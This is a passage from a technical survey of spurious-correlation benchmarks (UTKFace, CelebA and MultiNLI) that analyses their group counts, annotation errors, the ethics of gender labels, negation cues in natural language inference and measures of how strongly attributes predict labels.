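| Attribute | Male, aligned | Male, misaligned | Female, aligned | Female, misaligned |
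|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 8,229 adults | 822 children | 1,346 children | 134 adults |
| Race | 4,354 white | 435 non-white | 5,344 non-white | 534 white |

There are about ten aligned images for each misaligned one in every row and for both genders. Hong and Yang say that they set the probability of the label given the attribute to 0.9. This matches the race version, in which 89% of the white people are male and 92% of the non-white people are female. But in the age version, 98% of the adults are male and only 62% of the children are female. There, the probability of the attribute given the label is about 0.9.

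The distinction matters because a classifier has to infer the label from the image. In the age version, being an adult is very strong evidence of being male, while being a child is weak evidence of being female. By the same reasoning as for hair colour, an error-minimizing classifier should label an adult as female only if the other evidence favours female by more than 61 to one. It should label a child as male if the other evidence favours male by more than 1.6 to one. The 134 adult women are therefore likely to be the hardest group by far. Accuracy on the misaligned examples combines them with the boys, so it may hide much of the failure on the women. The age version also has six times as many male faces as female ones, whereas the genders are nearly balanced in the race version.

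Ordinary training does much better with race as the attribute than with age. Its unbiased accuracy was 87.4% with race and 72.3% with age, and its accuracy on the misaligned faces was 79.1% with race and 46.5% with age. The age version also has a stronger correlation among adults, fewer images in its smallest group and a less balanced label, so these results don't show that classifiers rely on age more readily than on race.

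Hong and Yang used a validation set to choose the epoch (the number of passes through the training data) with the best unbiased accuracy. They do not give the composition of the separate test set. Smaller groups make unbiased accuracy noisier but do not change its expected value. UTKFace should have enough adult women for a balanced test set, because Hong and Yang had to leave most of them out of training.

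### Different tasks under the same name

The list below covers only the combinations in a handful of papers, but they differ enough that readers can learn little about an experiment from the name "CelebA" or "UTKFace" alone.

| Dataset | Label | Attribute | Training data | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | blond hair | gender | official split | Sagawa and colleagues; Seo and colleagues |
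| CelebA | blond hair | gender | most non-blond women removed | Hong and Yang |
| CelebA | heavy makeup | gender | correlation as found | Nam and colleagues; Hong and Yang |
| CelebA | attractiveness, big nose or bags under the eyes | gender or youth | official split | Park, Lee and colleagues |
| UTKFace | gender | age, 20 and over against 10 and under | about 10 to 1 | Hong and Yang; Park, Jung and colleagues |
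| UTKFace | gender | race | about 10 to 1 | Hong and Yang |
| UTKFace | race | gender | about 10 to 1 | Park, Jung and colleagues |
| UTKFace | gender | age, over 35 against the rest, or race | 2, 3 or 4 to 1 | Park, Lee and colleagues |

The age versions of UTKFace differ in more than the strength of the correlation. Hong and Yang left out everybody between 11 and 19, which makes the attribute very easy to see. Park, Lee and colleagues divided people at 35, so men of 34 and 36 fall into different groups although nobody could reliably tell their ages apart. Nam and colleagues concluded that a cue does harm only when it is easier to learn than the label. If so, age should do much less harm in the second version, even at the same ratio. The second version also has equal numbers of men and women in its 10,000 training images, and its smallest groups have at least 1,000 images instead of 134.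 A method that succeeds on this version could still fail on Hong and Yang's.

Swapping the label and the attribute also changes accuracy. Park, Jung and colleagues used the same group counts as Hong and Yang for race and gender, but trained the classifier to predict race instead of gender. Ordinary training reached 65.7% on the misaligned faces and 79.5% overall on the unbiased measure, compared with Hong and Yang's 79.1% and 87.4%. Both teams used a pretrained ResNet-18 and images of the same size, though their other settings differed. Accuracy was probably lower with race as the label because networks learn gender more easily than race, so gender does more harm as a cue. SelecMix showed a similar asymmetry between gender and age.

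The names of these tasks are easy to misread. Park, Jung and colleagues use "UTKFace (gender)" for the task in which gender is the spurious attribute, but a reader could take it to mean the task of predicting gender.

Papers also select their final models differently. Hong and Yang chose the training epoch by validation accuracy. Park, Jung and colleagues say they report the model with the highest test accuracy on the misaligned examples, among the models that improved on the corresponding baseline's unbiased accuracy. Choosing by test results tends to inflate a score, so a method should be compared with a baseline from the same paper, even when two papers share a set of counts.

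### Found and selected correlations

One advantage of the full CelebA dataset is that nobody designed its correlation. Blond men are rare in it because they were rare among the celebrities whose photographs the makers collected. Engineers are likely to meet this kind of imbalance in practice, with one label rare and a cue that helps predict the label but does not determine it. However, researchers cannot make the correlation stronger or weaker without discarding images, and they cannot separate its effect from that of the rare label.

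Selection offers more control. With UTKFace, researchers can vary the ratio of aligned to misaligned images while keeping the photographs otherwise natural. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) does something similar with CelebA. It builds versions with increasingly strong correlations between hair and gender, and confirms that the task becomes harder for ordinary training relative to training that weights each group equally.

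Selection still changes more than the chosen attribute. Removing most adult women from UTKFace also removes most of the features associated with them, such as makeup, jewellery and certain hairstyles. Photographs of children may also differ in source. Children are uncommon among celebrities, so most of those in UTKFace probably come from web searches, and a network could use lighting, framing or image quality as a sign of age. A network trained on the selected images can learn these unintended cues as readily as wrinkles. In Waterbirds, the researchers knew that they had changed only the scene behind the bird, apart from the traces of pasting.

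Kärkkäinen and Joo criticise collecting faces with search terms such as "Asian boy", giving UTKFace as an example, because a search engine may return stereotypical faces or celebrities instead of a cross-section of people. If so, race and gender may be easier to recognise in UTKFace than in ordinary photographs. They are also concerned that actors in celebrity collections may look better than most people and that professional photographers took most of the pictures.

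### A cue that shares the face with the label

In face photographs, unlike in Waterbirds, the cue and the label overlap in the image. Hairstyle is one of the clearest signs of gender, so a network that focuses on the hair to classify its colour is still exposed to the cue. Makeup overlaps with the cue even more closely, since lipstick and eyeliner are worn on the features that distinguish men's faces from women's.

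Gender also correlates with many visible features, which can help a method that has imperfect information about it. Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on CelebA with the lipstick annotation in place of gender. They added four irrelevant annotations (eyeglasses, smiling, double chin and oval face), which together with lipstick and the label produced 64 groups. The resulting network scored 78.9% on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when group DRO used the true gender annotation and 37.8% for ordinary training under the same strong regularization. Lipstick was evidently close enough to gender to provide most of the benefit. Waterbirds has no obvious equivalent, because its only spurious cue is the background.

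Overlap creates another difficulty in UTKFace, where the attribute affects how hard the label is to predict. Even people struggle to tell a four-year-old boy from a four-year-old girl in a small image, especially when hair and clothes give little help. A network may misclassify boys partly because it associates children with girls and partly because young faces contain less information about gender. Unbiased accuracy does not separate these causes. Hong and Yang's best method reached 79.1% with age as the attribute, against 91.0% with race. Some of that difference may be impossible for any debiasing method to remove.

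As a control, researchers could train the same network on equal numbers of boys, girls, men and women. Its accuracy on each group would show what is achievable without the correlation. Nam and colleagues included such a control for coloured digits. Without one for faces, the gap between a method's score and 100% overstates how much the spurious attribute lowers accuracy.

### Errors and judgements in the annotations

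All the group counts depend on annotations, and even a low error rate can corrupt a small group. If annotators wrongly marked 1% of CelebA's non-blond men as blond, about 670 of the 1,387 photographs labeled as blond men would show men with other hair colors. Marking 1% of the blond women as male would account for another 230. The group of men with heavy makeup is even more vulnerable, because marking fewer than two in a thousand of the women with heavy makeup as male would account for half of it.

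Group DRO's results suggest that CelebA's group of blond men is less contaminated than this. Sagawa and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.3% with early stopping, which would be difficult if half the labels in the rarest group were wrong. This argument has limits, because a network can learn errors that follow a pattern. If annotators tended to mark light-brown hair as blond in bright sunlight, for instance, a network could reproduce their judgement and be scored as correct.

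Kärkkäinen and Joo's procedure for their own dataset, FairFace, shows how much work more reliable labels take. Three online workers judged the race, gender and age group of each face, and the researchers accepted an answer if at least two agreed. When all three disagreed, they asked three more workers and discarded the image if these did not agree either. They then trained a model on the results and checked by hand every image where the model's output differed from the annotation. Agreement among annotators is evidence of how a face looks to them, but it does not establish how the person identifies.

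Race is the least settled of the three UTKFace labels. Kärkkäinen and Joo point out that race is not a discrete concept and needs a clear definition before anyone collects data. They distinguish seven groups, including Middle Eastern and Latino faces, which they say no earlier large collection of everyday photographs had labelled. Hong and Yang's version has just two classes, white and non-white, so each of these faces has to be assigned to one or the other. The division may work in experiments, but the non-white faces share little beyond not being labelled white, and a network may learn different features for each population among them.

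CelebA has no race annotations, which limits what a score can measure, because hair colour very probably correlates with race as well as gender. A classifier could perform equally well on blond men and blond women and still make most of its errors on one racial group, without any loss in worst-group accuracy.

### The objection to CelebA's gender label

Bell and colleagues object that CelebA uses a binary gender attribute assigned by an outside annotator. They argue that using this attribute to study hair colour reinforces ideas about gender that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people, and they conclude that researchers should stop using CelebA for benchmarking. Even perfectly consistent annotation would not solve the problem they describe, because annotators would still be judging gender from a face and choosing between only two answers.

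Their own measurements, however, are one of the best arguments for keeping the dataset. They assess benchmarks partly by how much the accuracy of ordinary training varies across groups and how clearly the benchmark separates different methods. The standard deviation of ordinary training's accuracy across groups was 23.6 points for CelebA and 12.7 for Waterbirds. The standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods was 13.9 points for CelebA and 5.3 for Waterbirds. CelebA also scored highest of their eleven benchmarks on a measure of how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. It has more than 160,000 training images and uses natural photographs, a combination few alternatives can match.

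There is also an ethical argument for using gender labels. The hair-colour classifier never has to predict anyone's gender, and the research aims to stop it from using gender. Without some record of gender, researchers could not have discovered that a network with 95% average accuracy fails on most blond men. Engineers need the same kind of record to check a real product for similar failures.

None of this directly answers Bell and colleagues, who do not claim that CelebA measures the wrong thing. If the harm they describe is serious, it remains a problem even if CelebA measures well, and other datasets can serve some of the same purposes. CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, performed about as well as CelebA on most of Bell and colleagues' criteria. The remaining reason to use CelebA is to allow comparison with years of published results on the same data. That is a better reason to report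 it alongside other benchmarks than to choose it for new experiments. Researchers who use it can at least describe the attribute as annotated gender rather than present it as a fact about the people in the photographs.

The defence is weaker for UTKFace, which Bell and colleagues do not discuss. In its most common versions, gender is the label, so the classifier's task is to assign one of two genders to a face. Researchers could study spurious correlations by predicting age instead, with gender as the attribute, but ordinary training already reaches 92.0% in the SelecMix version of that task, which leaves debiasing methods much less room for improvement.

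## MultiNLI: negation words and contradiction

The correlation between negation words and contradiction in MultiNLI comes from the habits of the paid workers who wrote its sentences. Negation words are also part of what the sentences mean, so the correlation may not be spurious.

The task is natural language inference, in which the first sentence of each pair is the *premise* and the second is the *hypothesis*. An invented example of a premise is "The museum raised its ticket price in May."

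| Label | Hypothesis | If the premise is true, the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Museum tickets became more expensive. | must be true |
| Neutral | The museum needed money for a new roof. | may be true or false |
| Contradiction | The museum has never raised its ticket price. | must be false |

### How the hypotheses came to give away the label

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, took their premises from ten kinds of text, including government reports, travel guides and telephone conversations. For each premise, a paid worker wrote three hypotheses: one definitely correct, one that might be correct and one definitely incorrect, so the three labels are about equally common among the 433,000 pairs. The 387 workers wrote about 1,100 hypotheses each on average, which gave them good reason to look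 for quick methods. The quickest way to write a false sentence is often to negate the premise.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) looked for traces of such methods in MultiNLI and in SNLI, an older dataset that workers wrote in the same way from photo captions. For each word and label they computed log[p(word, label) / (p(word)·p(label))], which is positive when the two occur together more often than by chance. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strongly associated with contradiction. Entailed hypotheses tended to use vaguer words than the premise, such as "animal" for "dog". The SNLI instructions may have encouraged this, because their example turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors". Neutral hypotheses often added a cause or a purpose.

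To measure how much these habits reveal about the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Its accuracy was 53.9% on MultiNLI test pairs from the same kinds of text as the training data, 52.3% on MultiNLI pairs from other kinds, and 67.0% on SNLI. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35% on MultiNLI. The label describes a relation between two sentences, so a classifier that never sees the premise should do little better than guessing.

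### Six groups from four words

Sagawa and colleagues turned one of these traces into a spurious attribute. They mark a pair as having negation if the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", regardless of the premise. The two attribute values and three labels give six groups, which recent work such as *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* still uses.

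They could not use the official test set, because its labels are not public and the online leaderboards do not report accuracy by group. Instead they pooled the training and development sets, removed the few pairs without an agreed label, and randomly split the rest into 50% training, 20% validation and 30% test. The new training set has 206,175 pairs.

| Label | Without negation | With negation | Share with negation |
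|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 57,498 | 11,158 | 16.3% |
| Entailment | 67,376 | 1,521 | 2.2% |
| Neutral | 66,630 | 1,992 | 2.9% |
| Total | 191,504 | 14,671 | 7.1% |

The new split makes the rare groups large enough to measure accuracy on them reliably. Its test set should contain about 900 entailments with negation, compared with about 75 in an official development set of 10,000 pairs. If accuracy on that group is 70%, its standard error falls from about 5.3 points to 1.5.

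The larger test set has less reliable labels, however. Four further workers checked each pair in the official development and test sets, and the majority of the five votes decided the label. The training pairs, which make up about 95% of the pooled data, have only the label the writer intended. Williams and colleagues found that the writer's label differed from the majority label in 5.6% of the pairs that had both. The official split also kept each premise in a single set. If Sagawa and colleagues shuffled individual pairs, about three quarters of their test pairs share a premise with a training pair. For both reasons, scores on their split are not comparable with leaderboard scores.

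The four words also leave out most English negations. Sagawa and colleagues' rule counts "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later", an example of a contradiction from Williams and colleagues, as having no negation. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested a list of 21 words that includes "not" and contractions such as "didn't". These words occur in 31.6% of contradictions, about twice the share for the four words, but they are a weaker cue because only 53% of the hypotheses containing one are contradictions, compared with 76% for the four words.

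Their figures imply that about 14% of entailed and neutral hypotheses contain a word from the longer list, whereas only 2.6% contain one of the original four. So for each entailed or neutral pair that the original rule marks as negated, at least four others contain a negation that it misses. The groups "without negation" exclude only the four words most indicative of contradiction, so good accuracy on all six groups does not show that a network handles "not" correctly.

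### Which pairs are misaligned?

The 3,513 entailed and neutral pairs with a negation word, which make up 1.7% of the training set, are clearly misaligned. A pair with the hypothesis "The museum had never raised its price before" would be one of them, because the premise leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. The 11,158 contradictions with a negation word are clearly aligned.

The difficult examples are the 57,498 contradictions without negation, such as "The museum cut its ticket price in May." If negation is the expected attribute for a contradiction, they are all misaligned, and they outnumber the aligned contradictions by five to one. Sagawa and colleagues use them as their example of a group on which a network that has learned the correlation will make many errors.

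The counts suggest that the cue does little harm to contradictions without negation. Negation words are 6.4 times as common in contradictions as in other pairs, so finding one multiplies the odds of contradiction by 6.4. Finding none multiplies the odds by only 0.86, which gives a classifier little reason to change its prediction. The "bias-neutral" category described earlier therefore suits these contradictions better than "misaligned". In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, the worst of the six groups was neutral pairs with negation, as one would expect from the odds.

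Ordinary training also does less badly on MultiNLI than on the image datasets. Sagawa and colleagues report 82.5% average accuracy and 65.7% worst-group accuracy for BERT, a gap of 17 points, compared with 37 on Waterbirds and 54 on CelebA. Part of this gap may come from wrong labels. If writers had labelled about 223 contradictions with negation (2% of the 11,158 in the aligned group) as neutral, these would make up about one in nine of the neutral pairs with negation. A network that correctly classified them all as contradictions would lose 11 points of accuracy on that group.

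### Is negation spurious at all?

A bird remains the same bird in front of any background, but taking "never" out of "The museum has never raised its ticket price" turns a contradiction into an entailment. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, build their objection on this difference. They describe a feature by two probabilities:

- The *probability of necessity* is the chance that an example with the feature and the label would lose the label if something else that fits the context replaced the feature.
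- The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that an example with neither the feature nor the label would gain the label if someone added the feature.

They call a feature spurious to the extent that it is not sufficient for the label. A film director's name in a review is neither necessary nor sufficient for the review to be positive, so a classifier should ignore it. Negation is not sufficient for contradiction either, but it is often necessary, so even a perfect reader has to use it. But if the premise describes a woman as happy and in the hypothesis she angrily remarks that something "will not work", the pair is a contradiction with or without the "not".

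Other researchers treat the correlation itself as the fault. *Competency Problems* (2021) argues that in any task requiring language understanding, all correlations between simple features and labels are spurious, because they let a network succeed without that understanding. Ravuru and Srivastava call negation logically independent of the relation between the sentences. They contrast it with words such as "awful" in film reviews, which correlate with the label because they express the opinion the classifier has to detect.

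The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they consider different changes to the sentence. Joshi and colleagues replace the negation word and let the meaning change. Ravuru and Srivastava rewrite the hypothesis without the negation word but keep its relation to the premise, as when "has never raised its price" becomes "has always kept its price the same". The label should change after the first kind of edit but not the second, and a good classifier would get both right.

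Suppose a dataset starts with hypotheses that contain no negation, divided equally among the three labels, and someone adds the exact denial of each. Denying an entailment gives a contradiction, denying a contradiction gives an entailment, and denying a neutral hypothesis gives another neutral one. Negation would then be equally common under all three labels, so it would predict nothing by itself. Yet a classifier that could not detect negation would be unable to tell an entailment from the contradiction made by negating it. The correlation in MultiNLI is therefore an accident of how people wrote the data, and it is reasonable to call it spurious, even though negation itself affects which label is correct.

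A network can safely ignore the background on Waterbirds, but on MultiNLI it has to keep track of negation words and learn how they combine with the rest of the sentence and with the premise. Worst-group accuracy is still a sensible score for MultiNLI, since it depends only on whether the answers in each group are correct, but erasing negation from the network's features is a poor way to raise it.

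Joshi and colleagues tested erasure on cues other than negation. They used word overlap between premise and hypothesis as an example of a necessary feature. For an irrelevant feature, they added "!!" to a quarter of the MultiNLI hypotheses, 90% of them neutral. They then repeatedly removed from the network's features the directions that let a linear classifier detect the cue. Task accuracy hardly changed when they removed the punctuation, but removing the overlap caused a large drop on the misaligned pairs, which debiasing is supposed to help. Similarly, when Ravuru and Srivastava erased nine cues from BERT at once, including negation, accuracy on MultiNLI fell by about 15 points. Neither experiment isolates negation, but both fit the view that erasing a meaningful cue also destroys information that the task needs.

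Balancing the data has limits too. Joshi and colleagues trained a network only on pairs with high overlap, with all labels equally common, so overlap could not predict the label. The network did poorly on pairs with low overlap, especially entailments. They suggest that entailments with high and low overlap require different skills. For instance, recognizing that "the whole week" means "the entire week" requires vocabulary, while inferring a cold climate from "northern Canada" requires knowledge of the world. The same may be true of negation, so some groups might stay harder than others even for a network with no bias.

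### Cues outside the six groups

Only 7% of hypotheses contain one of the four negation words, so those pairs can account for at most 7 of the 18.5 points by which the hypothesis-only classifier beat always guessing the most common label. The classifier must have used other cues as well. In MultiNLI, "some" and "something" suggest entailment, and "because", "popular" and "many" suggest neutral. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) lists similar cues for SNLI, where "a human" suggests entailment, "waiting for" suggests neutral, and every hypothesis containing "nobody is" is a contradiction.

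Gururangan and colleagues checked whether networks given both sentences benefit from such cues. They called a test pair easy if the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled it correctly and hard if it had not. The best of their three networks scored 87.6% on the easy pairs and 64.1% on the hard ones. Some hard pairs may be difficult for any reader, so the 23.5-point gap is an upper estimate of what the cues contribute.

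The overlap cue depends on both the premise and the hypothesis. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) searched the MultiNLI training data for hypotheses whose words all appear in the premise. They found 2,158 that the premise entails and 261 that it does not. A network could therefore learn to answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the hypothesis's words. To test whether networks do this, they generated a test set called HANS, in which this rule is right half the time. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor."

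BERT and three older networks, all trained on MultiNLI, were almost always right when the correct answer was entailment. When it was not, they mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would score 50%. BERT was wrong on every pair that swapped the subject and object.

Word overlap may matter less within MultiNLI than results on HANS suggest. Joshi and colleagues tested a larger network, RoBERTa-large, on pairs with high overlap and no entailment. It scored 56.2% on pairs from HANS but 93.6% on pairs from MultiNLI's development set. They point out that HANS uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as passives with the roles reversed, so a network can fail because of unfamiliar grammar as well as reliance on overlap.

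The six groups also cannot show how the overlap cue interacts with negation. Of McCoy and colleagues' 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" followed by "I care". A network could get these right with a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever only the premise is negated. Sagawa and colleagues look for negation only in the hypothesis, so they would place any such pair labelled as a contradiction in their large group of contradictions without negation, where the shortcut would raise the score.

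Negation may not be the cue that networks use most. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model rewrite sentence pairs to remove one pattern while keeping the label correct, then measured how far BERT's probability for the associated label fell. It fell by 7.9 points when negation was removed from the hypothesis, compared with 11 to 15 points for three versions of word overlap and 11.1 points for hypotheses much longer than their premise, which BERT associates with neutral. These figures are upper limits, because an edit can change other features of the sentence and often removed several patterns at once. Still, they suggest that the standard MultiNLI benchmark tests for one of the weaker shortcuts in the dataset.

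### Removing one cue at a time

The most direct remedy is to delete the examples that create the correlation, but this can create a new one. Gururangan and colleagues point out that without the contradictions containing "no", the word would occur mostly in entailed and neutral hypotheses. In Sagawa and colleagues' training set, deleting the 11,158 contradictions with negation would leave 3,513 pairs with negation, none of them contradictions, so a network could learn that "never" rules out contradiction.

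Changing the training method instead of the data can lead a model to rely on another cue. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, studied this with six artificial tasks, each containing two planted cues. They applied three debiasing methods to BERT, each targeting only the first cue. In one task, BERT had to tell synonyms from antonyms in otherwise matching sentences. The first cue was a particular verb, and the second was whether the two sentences opened with the same phrase. The table shows how often BERT's answers agreed with each cue, where 0.5 means no reliance and 1 means complete reliance.

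| Training | Targeted cue | Other cue | Accuracy without either cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.75 | 67.6% |
| Reweighting | 0.49 | 1.00 | 67.1% |
| Product of experts | 0.50 | 1.00 | 70.1% |
| Confidence regularization | 0.42 | 0.83 | 66.6% |

Reweighting gives less weight to examples whose labels the targeted cue predicts well. A product of experts trains the network alongside a model that uses only the cue, so the network gains little by learning the cue too. Both methods removed the targeted cue's influence and increased reliance on the other cue in all six tasks. Confidence regularization, which makes the network less certain on examples with the targeted cue, did so in only three. None of the methods improved the underlying skill by more than a few points in any task.

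These tasks are much simpler than MultiNLI, and the planted cues are stronger than most natural ones, so the size of the effect may be different on MultiNLI. The mechanism plausibly still applies, because MultiNLI contains many other cues that a network could use instead. A method that raised accuracy on the six negation groups by making a network rely more on word overlap would look like a success.

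Debiasing against several cues at once may help. Ravuru and Srivastava used a weighted product of experts against all nine patterns they had found BERT to exploit. Accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, though the second figure varied by more than 4 points between runs, and accuracy on MultiNLI fell by no more than 1.2 points. RoBERTa-base, which is similar to BERT but more thoroughly pretrained, reached 74.5% on HANS without debiasing.

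## How much the spurious attribute predicts in each dataset

Group counts show, before any training, how much the spurious attribute could help a classifier. The simplest measure is *attribute-only accuracy*, the highest training accuracy a rule can reach using only that attribute. The best such rule assigns each attribute value the most common label among training examples with that value. If n(y, a) is the number of training examples with label y and attribute value a, and n is the total number of training examples, the rule's accuracy is (1/n) Σₐ maxᵧ n(y, a).

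On Waterbirds, the best rule that uses only the background predicts "landbird" for land and "waterbird" for water. It is correct on 3,498 land images and 1,057 water images, or 4,555 of 4,795 (95.0%). Predicting "landbird" for every image is correct 3,682 times (76.8%), so using the background raises accuracy by 18 points.

On CelebA, knowing the gender does not improve accuracy. The best guess is "not blond" for both men and women, which is correct for 66,874 men and 71,629 women, or 85.1% overall. On MultiNLI, the best rule predicts "contradiction" when there is a negation word (11,158 correct) and "entailment" when there is none (67,376 correct). Its accuracy is 38.1%, compared with 33.4% for always predicting "entailment".

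### The odds ratio

Attribute-only accuracy can miss a strong association, because it exceeds the accuracy of a constant guess only if the attribute changes the best guess. The *odds ratio* avoids this problem. In Waterbirds, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3,498 to 56 on land backgrounds, which gives odds of 62.5. On water backgrounds, the odds are 184 to 1,057, or 0.174. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 359. A ratio of 1 would mean that the background and the type of bird were unrelated.

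The table gives both measures for seven tasks. All its figures are original calculations from training counts, which come from Hill and colleagues for Waterbirds, the full CelebA hair task and MultiNLI, and from Hong and Yang for the rest. For MultiNLI, the odds ratio compares contradiction with the other two labels combined. Prevalence, as Kuang and colleagues define it, is the share of examples with a biased attribute value, using a threshold of 0.1.

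| Task | Always the commonest label | Attribute-only accuracy | Odds ratio | Prevalence | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 76.8% | 95.0% | 359 | 100% | 56 (1.2%) |
| CelebA, blond hair, full | 85.1% | 85.1% | 15 | 42% | 1,387 (0.9%) |
| CelebA, blond hair, reduced | 74.0% | 96.4% | 572 | 100% | 1,098 (1.5%) |
| CelebA, heavy makeup | 61.6% | 80.1% | 645 | 100% | 163 (0.1%) |
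| UTKFace, gender, with race as attribute | 55.1% | 90.9% | 100 | 100% | 435 (4.1%) |
| UTKFace, gender, with age as attribute | 85.9% | 90.9% | 101 | 100% | 134 (1.3%) |
| MultiNLI | 33.4% | 38.1% | 7 | 7% | 1,521 (0.7%) |

Several of the odds ratios follow from how the datasets were built. Waterbirds has about 19 aligned birds for each misaligned one in both classes, so its odds ratio is about 19 × 19, or 361. Both versions of UTKFace have about ten aligned faces for each misaligned one in both genders, which gives an odds ratio of about 100. In CelebA, removing 97% of the non-blond women raised the odds ratio from 15 to 572.

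The two UTKFace versions show why one measure is not enough. They have the same odds ratio and the same attribute-only accuracy, but that accuracy is 36 points above a constant guess in the race version and only 5 points above it in the age version. The age version is 86% male, so a classifier that always answers "male" is right 86% of the time.

An odds ratio also depends heavily on the smallest group. The makeup task has the highest ratio in the table because only 163 men in its training set wear heavy makeup. If annotators had given that label to another 163 men, the ratio would be half as large.

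*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tabulates the share of each label for each attribute value in Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. The table can be checked against the figures above, but its Waterbirds labels are swapped, so waterbirds appear to be the larger class. The swap doesn't affect either measure.

### How gender misleads without changing the best guess

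The odds ratio in the table, 15, is the ratio of the two thresholds calculated earlier for how strongly the hair must point to "blond", which were 48 for a man and 3.1 for a woman. The network therefore needs 15 times as much evidence from the hair to call a man blond as to call a woman blond.

Hong and Yang prove a general version of this result. If a classifier's scores are correct for data in which every label is equally common at each attribute value, adding log p(y|b) to the score of each label y makes them correct for the training data. Here p(y|b) is the share of label y among training examples with attribute value b. In CelebA, this changes the score for "blond" relative to "not blond" by log(22,880/71,629) = −1.1 for women and by log(1,387/66,874) = −3.9 for men.

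Both numbers are negative, so gender alone never makes "blond" the more likely label, but the difference of 2.7 between them remains when the network also uses the hair. Suppose a person's hair has an appearance that is ten times as likely on a blond person as on a non-blond one. The probability that the person is blond is then 76% for a woman and 17% for a man, so an accurate network would give them different labels for the same hair. As before, this assumes blond hair looks the same on men and women. It also assumes the network estimates probabilities well, which is doubtful for one trained until it fits every example.

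### Four properties under one name

The phrase "spurious correlation" covers datasets that differ in the strength of the association, the share of examples that the attribute affects, the balance of the labels and the rarity of the smallest group. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, separate some of these by treating an input x as a combination of core features, which determine the label, and an attribute a. By Bayes' rule,

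P(y|x) = [P(core|y) / P(core)] × [P(a|y, core) / P(a|core)] × P(y).

The first factor is the legitimate evidence. The second can mislead the classifier if the attribute is correlated with a label in training, or if some attribute values are rare. The last favours common labels regardless of the attribute. On this basis, Yang and colleagues classify Waterbirds as having a spurious correlation, an attribute imbalance and a class imbalance. They list a spurious correlation and a class imbalance for CelebA. For MultiNLI they list only an attribute imbalance, although it is a standard benchmark for spurious correlations.

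Normalized mutual information, 2I(A;Y) / (H(A) + H(Y)), measures how strongly the spurious attribute A is related to the label Y. I(A;Y) is the information they share, and H is entropy. The measure runs from 0, when the two are unrelated, to 1, when each determines the other. Calculated from the group counts, it is 0.67 for Waterbirds, 0.11 for CelebA and 0.04 for MultiNLI.

The score for MultiNLI is low partly because few sentences contain a negation word. Mutual information averages over all examples, so it depends on how often a cue appears as well as how strong it is. Even if every pair with a negation word were a contradiction, and the totals for each label stayed the same, the score would reach only 0.12. But a negation word is quite informative when it appears, raising the share of contradictions from 33% to 76%.

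How often the attribute matters may also explain some differences between methods. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues point out that negation words help a classifier in only a small proportion of cases, and suspect this is why their MultiNLI results differed from those on the other datasets. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* reports significant gains from whitening on Waterbirds and CelebA but not on MultiNLI. It suggests that negation may not be a "simple" feature, meaning one that accounts for much of the variance in a network's representation. One possible reason is that negation is rare. A yes-or-no feature present in a share p of examples has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.07 for negation and 0.24 for gender in CelebA. This is only suggestive, because a network can represent a rare feature on a larger scale than a common one.

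Class imbalance causes problems even when no spurious attribute is involved. CelebA is imbalanced because few people in it are blond, while MultiNLI is balanced across its three labels.

The smallest group can be rare because of the correlation or because its label or attribute value is rare overall. If the label and attribute were unrelated but the total for each of their values stayed the same, Waterbirds would have 825 waterbirds on land instead of 56, and CelebA would have about 10,200 blond men instead of 1,387. MultiNLI would have about 4,900 entailments with negation instead of 1,521, which is still only 2.4% of its training set. The correlation therefore explains most of the rarity in the two image datasets, but the scarcity of negation words matters more in MultiNLI.

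A small share of a dataset can still be many examples. Entailments with negation are a smaller share of MultiNLI than waterbirds on land are of Waterbirds, but there are 1,521 of them compared with 56 waterbirds on land, so a network has far more opportunity to learn from the exceptions in MultiNLI.

### Shapes of biased distributions

Kuang and colleagues describe a dataset by the magnitude and prevalence of its biases. The magnitude of an attribute value is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that they compare with the threshold. They distinguish three types of dataset: high magnitude with high prevalence, high magnitude with low prevalence, and low magnitude with low prevalence. Low magnitude with high prevalence is impossible, because prevalence counts only values whose magnitude exceeds the threshold.

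Their formula gives magnitudes of 0.43 for land and 0.96 for water in Waterbirds. UTKFace, with race as the attribute, has magnitudes of 0.58 for white faces and 0.52 for non-white faces, and the reduced CelebA hair task has 0.46 for men and 1.33 for women. These three datasets belong to the type with high magnitude and high prevalence. MultiNLI is closest to the type with high magnitude and low prevalence, with 0.41 for sentences that contain a negation word and 0.003 for the rest.

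The full CelebA hair task fits none of the types well. Its magnitudes are 0.18 for men and 0.03 for women, so with a threshold of 0.1 only "male" is a biased value. All women then count as bias-neutral, and blond men are the only misaligned group. This is more sensible than calling blond women misaligned, which a strict reading of Nam and colleagues' definition requires. But the result depends on the threshold. At 0.2 CelebA would have no biased values, and at 0.02 it would have two.

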